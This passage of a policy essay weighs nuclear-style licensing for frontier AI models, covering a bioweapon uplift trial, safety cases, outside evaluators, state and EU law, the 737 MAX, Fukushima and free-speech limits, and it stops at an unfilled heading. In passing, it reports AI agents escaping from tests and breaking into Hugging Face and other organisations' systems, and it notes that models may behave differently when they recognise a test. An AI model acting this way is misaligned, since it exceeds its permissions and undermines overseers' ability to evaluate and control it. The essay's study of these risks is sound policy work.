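Another change would let companies replace some calculation methods without asking the NRC first, provided they had an acceptable programme for testing their models. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) supported the package in a letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but warned that the drive to remove prescriptive rules could unintentionally create new safety vulnerabilities. Under a new test described in the letter, an operator could change its plant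 without approval only if the change raised the yearly chance of core damage by less than 5 in 10 million. The NRC would rely more on the companies' own analysis than it does now, but it could still hold them to numerical limits.

### One test for biological weapons

AI developers test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they usually report the results in a *system card*, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 is several models old, but its figures make the test easy to follow.

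Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Opus 4 with its usual safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points, so the average score was about 2.5 times as high with the model.

Anthropic both ran the test and set the limit. Based on its own study of how an attack might unfold, it judged that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that five or more would add significant risk. It set those numbers without a public hearing, and outsiders who thought 2.8 was too high had no body to petition.

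A regulator with the NRC's habits would probably have questioned the margin of error. If the true averages were at the far ends of their ranges, the multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but it would be hard to say with 95% confidence that the multiple was under 2.8.

The regulator might also have noticed that the trial could not have reached the upper limit. The internet group averaged 25%, so even if everyone with Opus 4 had scored perfectly, the multiple would have been only four. Anthropic ran other biology tests, so this doesn't show that its overall judgement was wrong. But a regulator with the power to demand answers could have required Anthropic to redesign the trial.

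Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested Opus 4 under voluntary agreements before its release, but neither could block the release.

Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the danger, even though the result of 2.5 was below the limit of 2.8. It released the model with stricter safeguards, including filters to block dangerous biology questions and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. The decision was cautious, arguably more so than the limit required, but a less careful company could have treated the same result as a pass.

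### From a test result to a safety case

A *safety case* is meant to explain why passing a test makes a model safe, which a test result alone doesn't do. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, someone independent reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator or a company's board then uses it. Anyone reading a safety case should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

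In a safety case for Opus 4, Anthropic would have to state what level of risk is acceptable, argue that a multiple below 2.8 keeps the risk under that level, and specify when the argument stops applying. In an example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in connecting the model to other tools, and for some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case. This requirement serves roughly the same purpose as the NRC's 50-degree rule.

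British regulators use safety cases widely, and most practitioners think they work, though there is little hard evidence either way. Critics say safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write and difficult to review. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is.

The same sketch requires the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below 1 in 10 million. It would take about 30 million years without such an event to be 95% sure that the model meets this target. A developer could instead try to show it by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards. If an attacker has to beat three safeguards, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. With 100 serious attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 in 10 million. But the calculation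 is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If one prompt gets past all three, the real risk is far higher, just as the loss of a shared power supply can disable two pumps at once.

*Affirmative safety* adds a requirement that the developer meet a limit set by someone else. Without that requirement, a company can write a safety case for its own board and decide for itself what counts as safe enough. The 2024 paper of that name, by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues, also asks for evidence about the company itself, such as how well it protects its secrets and how it would respond to an emergency.

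### Who could check in late 2026

By the end of 2026, outsiders could see much more of the leading developers' work than when Anthropic released Opus 4. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with agreements to embed staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

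Governments have also gained some powers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

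| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's own review process | OpenAI decides what to publish | OpenAI's alone |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access much like an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | None announced |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | None announced |
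| SB 53 | Safety plans, reports on new models, and incident reports | Companies publish the plans and model reports, with some redactions | None, but fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate models itself | Must protect trade secrets | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

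Only the European Commission, like the NRC, can keep a product off the market against the developer's wishes. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to find a problem before it can act. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests, but some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which would put those tests outside the Commission's authority.

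The fines under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. A developer that earns $500 million a month from a model would earn back a $1 million fine in about an hour and a half. Bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine. Ziosi treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

The embedded evaluators may well learn more than a state official reading reports, because they can watch how a decision is made and ask the engineers about it. But they are there at the company's invitation, whereas a utility can't ask an NRC resident inspector to leave after a critical report. Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training.

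### Why the developer should carry the burden of proof

Reliance on the developer's own analysis is one important reason to favour licensing, even though it sounds like a weakness. Somebody has to bear the consequences when the evidence is unclear, and a licence assigns them to the developer, who is best able to clarify it.

Suppose 100 models are ready for release and ten are dangerous. Tests clearly identify two of the dangerous models and 70 of the safe ones, but are inconclusive for the other 28, eight of which are dangerous. If the government has to prove danger, it can stop only two models, and developers can release the other eight dangerous ones. If developers have to prove safety, they can't yet release any of the 28, including the 20 that are safe.

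Requiring developers to prove safety has a real drawback, and anyone who thinks that very few models are dangerous will find it too great. But it also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. A developer that has to prove safety can't release a model it has tested only lightly, as it could if the government had to prove danger and the evidence was unclear. Shavell's point that firms often understand their risks better than officials do is normally an argument for leaving precautions to the firm, but here it is also a reason to make the firm show what it knows.

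Registration or reporting wouldn't have the same effect, because a developer could file a thin report and carry on. Certifying each model could put the same burden on the developer, though, so this argument supports requiring some kind of approval more than it supports licensing the company.

### A review without limits or methods

Putting the burden of proof on the developer only helps if the regulator can judge the proof. For the cladding, the NRC has a limit, a code of its own, and experiments that show how far to trust both codes. A regulator that received Anthropic's figure of 2.5 would have none of these. It could check the arithmetic, but it would have no agreed basis for passing or failing the result. It would probably use the developers' limits, since nobody else has written any.

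In one respect AI is easier to check than a reactor. The NRC can't break a pipe at Palo Verde to see what happens, so it has to rely on calculations, whereas an AI regulator with enough access could run the actual model and repeat the developer's test. But the result is hard to interpret. Testers will underestimate the danger if they don't know how to draw out the model's full abilities, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Engineers in Idaho could let a reactor accident happen on a small scale, but an AI trial has to stop at a written plan or at laboratory work with something harmless. How well either predicts a real attack is largely a matter of judgement.

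Reactor licensing also began without firm limits. The Atomic Energy Commission had licensed power reactors for well over a decade before it adopted the 2,200-degree limit. It started to write firm criteria in 1971, after small experiments suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach the core. Because the operators already held licences, the commission could apply the new criteria to existing plants as well as new ones. An AI regulator could likewise start with rough limits and tighten them as it learns.

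Early licences for frontier AI might be weak evidence of safety. The first reactor licences relied partly on cooling calculations that proved less reliable than the commission had believed, and people living near the plants had no way to know that. Approval from a regulator that can't check the developer's analysis may be worse than no approval if it leads everyone else to stop looking for problems.

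The regulator would also need people who can check the developer's safety analysis, and there are few of them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Moves like these spread knowledge between companies and government, but they also mean reviewers may be judging the work of former colleagues or future employers.

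### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can lose track of what it is approving. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of a manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf while they remain on the manufacturer's payroll. In a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure, according to the 2020 report of the House transportation committee.

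The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down on the signal of a single sensor. An early version could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, which Boeing later raised to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the change, and key FAA certification engineers said they had not known about it. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

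Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

Boeing wrote the safety analysis, as is normal, and the FAA could not have written it instead. The problem was that Boeing changed the aircraft and left out evidence that undermined its assumptions, and too few people at the FAA were able to notice. AI licensing would need something like the NRC's 50-degree rule to reveal such changes, and reviewers who can see the raw test results as well as the developer's summary.

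*Catastrophic Liability* recommends aviation's rules on software documentation and outside validation as a model for AI, and argues that they have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. The 737 MAX shows a limit of such rules. They are good at establishing that software does what its specification requires, but MCAS largely did that, and the specification itself was wrong. Similarly, a developer could document perfectly that its filters block every topic on a list when the list omits something dangerous.

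### What went wrong at Fukushima

The Japanese parliament's inquiry into Fukushima, which reported in July 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulators also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to.

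The inquiry also looked at an earlier decision not to require plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Japan's nuclear safety commission had asked the operators, who already wrote their own safety analyses, to write the regulator's justification for that decision too, and they did. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who describe how "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan before the accident let serious problems persist while the formal procedures looked sound.

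The regulators already had the information, so more technical skill would not have helped much. They lacked independence, because the main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An AI regulator inside a department whose job is to help the country win the AI race would have much the same problem. A right to publish offers some protection, because public warnings are harder to overlook. This is a reason to value METR's arrangement with Anthropic even though METR can't stop a release.

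Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry. The authority's rules forbid placing important safety equipment above an active geological fault. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the second reactor at the Tsuruga plant restart because the operator, which had the burden of proof, could not rule out an active fault underneath.

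## The objection that AI is general-purpose software

Japan's regulator could refuse to let the Tsuruga reactor restart because it had a specific question to settle, whether an active fault lay underneath. Many opponents of licensing doubt that anyone could ask such a specific question about a language model, because a model is *general-purpose software*, which serves many unrelated uses, most of which its maker neither chooses nor sees. Web browsers are also general-purpose software, and making one doesn't require a safety licence.

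The objection contains four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- AI consists of ordinary software and hardware, so a licence for it would burden computing in general.
- Harm depends on how people use a model, so the rules should apply to uses.
- A model has so many uses that no regulator could define "safe".
- Software may be protected speech, which in the United States limits the government's power to demand permission in advance.

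### Is there a distinct part to license?

In her 2023 article for TIME, Khlaaf argues that AI systems have no unique software component that could justify a general licensing scheme. Even generative AI uses deep neural networks, a technique she dates to the 1970s. She expects any such scheme to heavily impede the use of software and hardware as a whole, and to reserve basic building blocks for a privileged few.

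A chatbot, a spam filter and an app that sorts holiday photos can all use the same programming libraries and run on the same kind of chip. Most of the computation in all three is multiplying large tables of numbers. A law that required a licence for "neural networks" would cover all of them, as well as many computer-science students' coursework.

But a government can draw the line by quantity. California's SB 53, which requires disclosure but no licence, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A good graphics card in a home computer manages roughly 100 trillion operations a second, so it would need

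$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{14}} = 10^{12} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 32,000 years. A data centre with 100,000 specialised chips could do the same work in about a month. No photo app comes anywhere near the threshold.

Reactors also contain plenty of ordinary parts. Khlaaf herself notes that nuclear regulators control everything in a plant "down to literal concrete". Most uses of concrete don't need the NRC's approval, but using it to hold back a reactor's radiation does. Similarly, ordinary chips and code could need approval once a company assembles enough of them to train a frontier model.

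Uranium is a better example for Khlaaf's side. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that a chain reaction needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few people can get, and that AI has no equivalent ingredient. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. That makes an AI licence harder to enforce than a reactor licence, though it would still be clear who needed one.

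A compute threshold is also a crude measure of danger. A small model trained only on viral genetics might use a tiny fraction of $10^{26}$ operations and still be more dangerous to release than a large chatbot. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also cover many harmless models, which would make Khlaaf's warning about overreach realistic.

### Should the rules apply to uses instead?

In autumn 2020, England's public health agency temporarily lost track of nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests because it was using an old Excel file format with too few rows. Contact tracers started work on those cases days late. Requiring Microsoft to get a licence to make spreadsheets would have made little sense, because Excel was harmless in millions of offices and the agency only had to change how it handled its data.

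Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a criminal who uses a model to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. The criminal asks the model to gather public information about the employees, then to write each one a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no information showing whether the emails are for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

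They would therefore rely mainly on defences at the point where the attack arrives, such as email filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, they would screen people who try to buy dangerous materials. Horowitz and Kahn add that existing institutions govern almost every area where companies and governments might apply AI, from bank loans to weapons testing.

This seems right for most uses. If a bank's model unfairly refuses loans, the banking regulator knows what makes a lending decision fair, and a specialist in frontier AI probably doesn't.

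But regulating uses can also involve licences. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples is self-driving cars, where they credit regulators with a light touch backed by the "ever-present threat of license revocation". They think losing its licence was a big reason Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo. The licence covered operating on public roads, but it gave officials the same kind of power that the NRC used at Peach Bottom. In their essay, they even call nuclear power, as opposed to nuclear weapons, the right analogy for accidents involving AI applications.

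Regulating uses isn't necessarily cheaper, either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so, citing the EU AI Act and several state bills. For example, if 100,000 organisations each spent $10,000 a year on compliance, the total would be $1 billion, more than the $850 million for 17 full reviews of new models. Each organisation would also have to assess a model that it didn't build and can't see inside.

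Rules on uses also do little about harm a model causes before it has any users. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. No customer had misused them, and no bank or hospital regulator had authority over the test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to be tried in less critical settings before anyone trusts it in consequential ones, but here the harm happened in the setting that was supposed to be safe. A rule covering this kind of harm would have to apply to the developer.

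The arguments are more evenly balanced on misuse. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful both to a hospital's IT department and to a gang that wants to extort the hospital. Hacking is already illegal, so another rule on how models are used won't stop the gang. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding attacks. They note that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of cyberdefence.

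They concede that such transitions can be painful. They note that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also accept that attackers don't have to wait for the slow adoption that delays AI's effects on the economy, and that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

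A licence could provide the same time, but Kapoor and Narayanan worry that the restrictions would spread. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a government determined to keep a capability out of circulation would have to restrict those models too, then online access to capable models, and perhaps research. This is a good argument against a licence meant to keep capabilities scarce permanently. It is weaker against one that holds a model back for a few weeks while hospitals fix their software, although a government with the power to delay a release might well be tempted to extend that power.

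Their essay also calls an intervention "extraordinary", and so in need of stronger justification, if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A licensing law passed by Congress wouldn't bypass those procedures, but it would still act on harm that hasn't happened yet. Whether it restricted people who aren't directly responsible would depend on the danger. If a criminal misuses a model, the developer has only supplied a tool, but if a model escapes from a test, the developer is responsible in much the same way as the operator of a leaking reactor.

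### Can a regulator define "safe"?

Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI's broad range of uses with those of nuclear technology, which matters to world politics mainly because of weapons. They don't claim that nobody can define a safe model. They argue mostly against an "IAEA for AI", and one of the bodies they recommend as a better example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. So someone who accepts their argument could still support a licence.

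The FDA deals with the variety of uses a drug can have by approving it for a particular condition. Doctors can then prescribe it for other conditions, but the company has only had to show that the drug is safe and effective for the approved one.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety is undefinable for a general model. She borrows the term *operational design domain* from self-driving cars, where it means the set of conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. A car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight, and its maker would make no claim about icy lanes at night. General-purpose models have no such boundary. They have so many applications, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf calls evaluating their safety "intractable".

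The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) similarly says that the meaning of "safety" depends on the application. For a robot, it means moving without hurting anyone, and in healthcare it means drawing reliable conclusions.

However, reactors produce electricity, which has at least as many uses as a language model. People use it to run both ventilators and scam call centres. When the NRC reviews a reactor's safety, it assesses whether the plant might release radiation. It doesn't consider how customers use the electricity, which has no bearing on that risk.

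An AI regulator could likewise ask about a few severe harms and ignore everything else, including whether a model gives good legal advice. Developers have already drawn up similar lists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with published policies. The policies it covers set thresholds for dangerous model capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating without human help, and automating AI research.

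The comparison with electricity works better for some dangers than others. A meltdown harms people through the plant, not the electricity, so the NRC can ignore how the electricity is used. A model that escapes from a test is similar, because the harm doesn't come through the product. But a model that helps someone make a virus does harm through its answers, which are the product. A regulator worried about this has to consider what users do, though it can limit itself to the few uses that could end in disaster.

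Even with a short list of harms, testers have to draw out the model's full abilities. A licence could narrow the search by specifying the conditions it covers. For instance, it might cover a model that runs only on the developer's computers and can't reach the internet during tests. The developer would need a new analysis to give the model internet access or publish its weights.

### Why software fails differently

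Khlaaf's 2023 paper also raises a more technical problem. Fault trees work for reactors because parts such as pumps wear out at rates engineers can measure.

Software fails because of flaws in its design, not because it wears out, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions arise. A program that gives the wrong answer to one input in 100 is no safer with a second copy as a backup, because both copies give the same wrong answer. Khlaaf therefore rejects the use of fault trees and other hardware methods on AI systems.

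AI safeguards have the same weakness, even if they rarely fail in tests. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and post it online for others.

This rules out copying some of the NRC's calculations, but the NRC also has experience with software in reactors. Since the 1990s it has expected applicants with digital safety systems to consider whether one software error could disable every copy of a system at once and, if so, to have another way of doing the same job. The AI equivalent would be a safeguard that works on a different principle, such as cutting off a model's internet access instead of adding a second filter trained on the same examples.

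Khlaaf recommends methods that look at the whole system and its surroundings, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says that methods from reactor and aircraft engineering can be applied to general-purpose AI. The two sources are closer than they appear, since Khlaaf objects to borrowing hardware methods, not to borrowing from safety engineering in general.

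She also separates what a system is meant to do from what makes it safe. A self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. As a safety requirement, it also mustn't cross into another lane if that would force other road users to brake or swerve too sharply. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause crashes. Similarly, a developer can show that its model works as intended by showing that it follows instructions, but a regulator would also need to know how the model might affect everyone else.

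Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, agree that nobody can fully identify the uses and risks of a general-purpose model. They see this as a reason for defence in depth, because it gives some protection against failures that nobody predicted. They cite a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed or were out of action, and the last one prevented a detonation. Cybersecurity experts already use layered defences for ordinary software, so the approach doesn't depend on AI being like a reactor.

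### Is a model protected speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to require permission before publication, a requirement lawyers call a *prior restraint*. If a trained model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release it begins to resemble requiring a licence to print a newspaper.

The best-known precedent is about encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle that encrypted messages. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish it abroad or online. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges found the licensing rules unconstitutional. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The third judge thought that most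 people want encryption code for what it does, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

The rules failed largely because of their licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer a case to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge the outcome in court. The judges said that a valid scheme may restrain speech only for a short, fixed period, must allow quick review by a court, and must require the government to go to court itself and prove its case.

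*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for AI. The judges stressed that much software isn't expressive. According to an article in Lawfare, the court later agreed to rehear the case, which set the opinion aside, and the government loosened its rules before there was another ruling.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that the First Amendment protects a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces. Unlike Snuffle's source code, weights are unreadable to people and only instruct a machine. The training methods that engineers write and discuss are probably protected. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, which may influence how they read the cases, but they can cite several later rulings that upheld rules on software because of what it does. In one, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions argued that code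 is speech, but the court let the prosecution continue.

Other writers are divided on whether the First Amendment protects AI models and their output. One Lawfare article says the government can restrict model weights based on what they do, because weights generally express nothing. Another considers language models close to "pure speech", which would give them the strongest protection. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that a model's output is speech, not conduct. Salib argues instead that the output expresses neither the maker's thoughts nor the user's, so it has no protected speaker, although rules on tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers, still receive some scrutiny. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of these questions.

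Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them in some circumstances. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government ban a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a court would accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of an AI, which might seem too abstract.

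The greatest difficulty for nuclear-style licensing is the burden of proof. A reactor applicant has to show that its plant is safe, but under the rules for prior restraints the government has to justify a refusal. In the earlier example of 100 models, this change would let the regulator stop only two of the ten dangerous ones. So if a court decided that weights were speech, the United States could still license AI, but it might be unable to make developers prove that their models are safe, the requirement that most encourages thorough testing.

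A statute might keep part of this advantage. Congress could require specific tests and let the regulator refuse any application that omitted them. Once the tests were complete, the government would have to justify a refusal. The deadline would also have to be much shorter than the 12 or 18 months allowed for a reactor. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

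Congress could also license the training run and leave publication alone. The *Bernstein* judges noted that a newspaper needs a building permit for a new printing plant, as anyone else would, and that requiring one poses little danger of censorship. A permit to run 100,000 chips for a month looks more like a building permit than Snuffle's export licence did, particularly if the rule applies regardless of what the model can write. A rule that depended on the model's output would be harder to defend.

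The government's current approach is more vulnerable to challenge. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration hasn't published its framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. Unclear criteria and wide official discretion were among the main faults the judges found in the encryption rules. A licence created by a public statute would be easier to defend.

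### Five technologies compared

The word "software" covers products with very different risks. The table compares three kinds of software with a frontier model and a reactor on the four features that the case for licensing relies on.

| Technology | Few developers, very high costs? | Small chance of catastrophe? | Harm to outsiders? | Must a regulator rely on the developer's analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
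| Spreadsheet | No. A student can write a simple one | No. Mistakes can be expensive, but people can usually correct them | Sometimes, as with England's Covid tests | Rarely. Users can check the sums |
| Operating system | Yes. A few firms supply most devices | Doubtful. Attacks can spread worldwide, but engineers can repair the machines | Yes. One infected computer can attack others | Largely, for systems with secret code |
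| Strong encryption | No. Snuffle's code filled fewer than four printed pages | Doubtful. It can hide a plot but can't carry one out | Some, when it shields criminals | No. Outside experts can test a published method |
| Frontier model | Yes, at the frontier | Plausible for cyberattacks, disputed for extinction | Yes, as Hugging Face found | Yes, and there are no agreed limits to check it against |
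| Reactor | Yes. Two at Vogtle cost about $35 billion | Yes. Three major accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | Yes. Fukushima forced about 100,000 people from their homes | Yes, but the NRC has its own codes and limits |

On these features, a frontier model is more like a reactor than a spreadsheet or encryption. It costs far more to build than ordinary software, few companies can build one, and it could plausibly do much more harm.

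Operating systems are the hardest case for supporters of licensing because they largely share the other three features and lack only a clear tail risk. In the 2000s, computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows and did billions of dollars of damage, but governments never responded by licensing operating systems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these worms as a classic example of the danger of relying on one product. Someone who thinks a frontier model's worst case is about as bad as a Windows worm should probably favor regulating it like Windows. The case for treating it differently depends on tail risk, the feature with the weakest evidence.

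The history of encryption is a reason not to overestimate that risk. The US government controlled the export of encryption software because it feared helping criminals and foreign enemies, and it opened a criminal investigation of one programmer. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, court rulings and executive action later rolled the controls back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The controls were bound to be evaded because one student could write an encryption program, whereas no student can yet build a frontier model alone. But the officials also underestimated how much good encryption would do, and an AI regulator could make the same mistake.

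The table leaves out two ways in which a frontier model is like other software. It has a vast range of uses, and copies cost almost nothing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints. A model kept in its developer's data centre is quite like a power plant, because it has a known location and an owner who can switch it off, but it becomes much more like encryption software once its weights are public.

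### Nuclear-grade rigour for today's systems

Khlaaf objects partly that AI companies don't take the nuclear analogy far enough. In her TIME article, she notes that Sam Altman asked for licences for models above a capability threshold while describing the EU AI Act as "over-regulating" and OpenAI's existing systems as not high-risk. She argues that if AI is comparable to nuclear power, the systems people use today also need nuclear-level scrutiny.

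She uses the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada to show how small failures combine into large ones. A *race condition*, a bug in which two parts of a program interfere by using the same data at once, silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. Power lines were also sagging into overgrown trees, and without alarms the operators didn't realise how serious the situation had become. About 50 million people lost power. No single fault would have looked catastrophic to an inspector.

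Khlaaf says that nuclear-level methods already exist for the hardware, software and data in AI systems, and that companies could adopt them now for high-risk applications. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that many AI systems would count as unsafe for military use under long-established engineering principles. These claims are a problem for a developer that supports licensing only for some future model, but less so for someone who wants licensing for the models of 2026, several of which have already broken into other organisations' systems.

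Reviewing every AI product as strictly as a reactor would be far too expensive. At $50 million each, reviews of 1,000 products would cost $50 billion. But nuclear regulators don't apply the same rules to everything in a plant. The NRC's strictest quality rules cover equipment that safety depends on, such as emergency pumps, and not office printers. On the same principle, a hospital that used a model to set drug doses would need much stronger evidence than an advertising agency that used the same model to write copy.

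That amounts to regulating uses, which fits Khlaaf's opposition to a general licence but fits less well with her argument that failures combine. If many products share a flawed model, a hospital regulator might find the flaw in a dosing tool and a bank regulator might find it in a loan system, but neither would be responsible for examining the model itself.

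## Licensing the company or the model

Congress could put one agency in charge of examining frontier models, but it would still have to decide whether the agency should license models, activities or companies. The four similarities describe an industry and its risks, so someone could accept all four and still not know which to license.

Reactor licensing seldom forces a choice between licensing the company and licensing the reactor, because the design, the construction and the operator all meet at one site. In AI, a model can be built and used at different times and by different operators. Suppose a company trains a model from January to April, uses it to help build a successor in May, and releases it to the public in July. In October a thief copies the model's weights.

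A licence for the model would apply in July, when the company wants to release it. A licence for a stage of development would apply in January, when training starts, or in May, when the model begins to help build the next one. The company would need a company licence before January, and its conditions would still apply in October, when the company should have been guarding the weights.

### Approving each model

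Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes *approval regulation* for frontier AI, in which a company can't sell a product, and sometimes can't develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experimental evidence. The United States already regulates new drugs and aircraft designs this way.

The drug rules came out of a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling if the agency didn't object within 60 days. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for the agency's approval.

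Salvador's scheme for AI follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. It covers any training run above a high computing threshold. Before January, the company in the example would apply for permission to train. It would describe the model, forecast how its capabilities would grow, and show that agreed security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. The company would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a "deployment card" with the conditions for its use.

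The forecast is useful because it tests whether the company understands what it is building. Suppose the company predicts that its model will solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training and 40% at the end. If the model already solves 50% at the halfway point, the regulator learns months before release that the company doesn't understand its model.

Writing the requirements during training would also avoid a weakness of Anthropic's 2025 biology trial, in which the company set its own limit. The regulator would set the limit before anyone saw the result, and could reject a trial that was unable to reach it. But Salvador counts knowing what the limit should be among the main obstacles, along with designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets it.

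Salvador cites American commercial aviation as evidence that approval works, noting that it had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, but it excludes the 346 people who died in two crashes of the FAA-certified 737 MAX, because both happened abroad. Aircraft designs also last for decades, so one review can cover thousands of nearly identical planes, while an AI company may replace its model within months.

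### What the United States did in 2026

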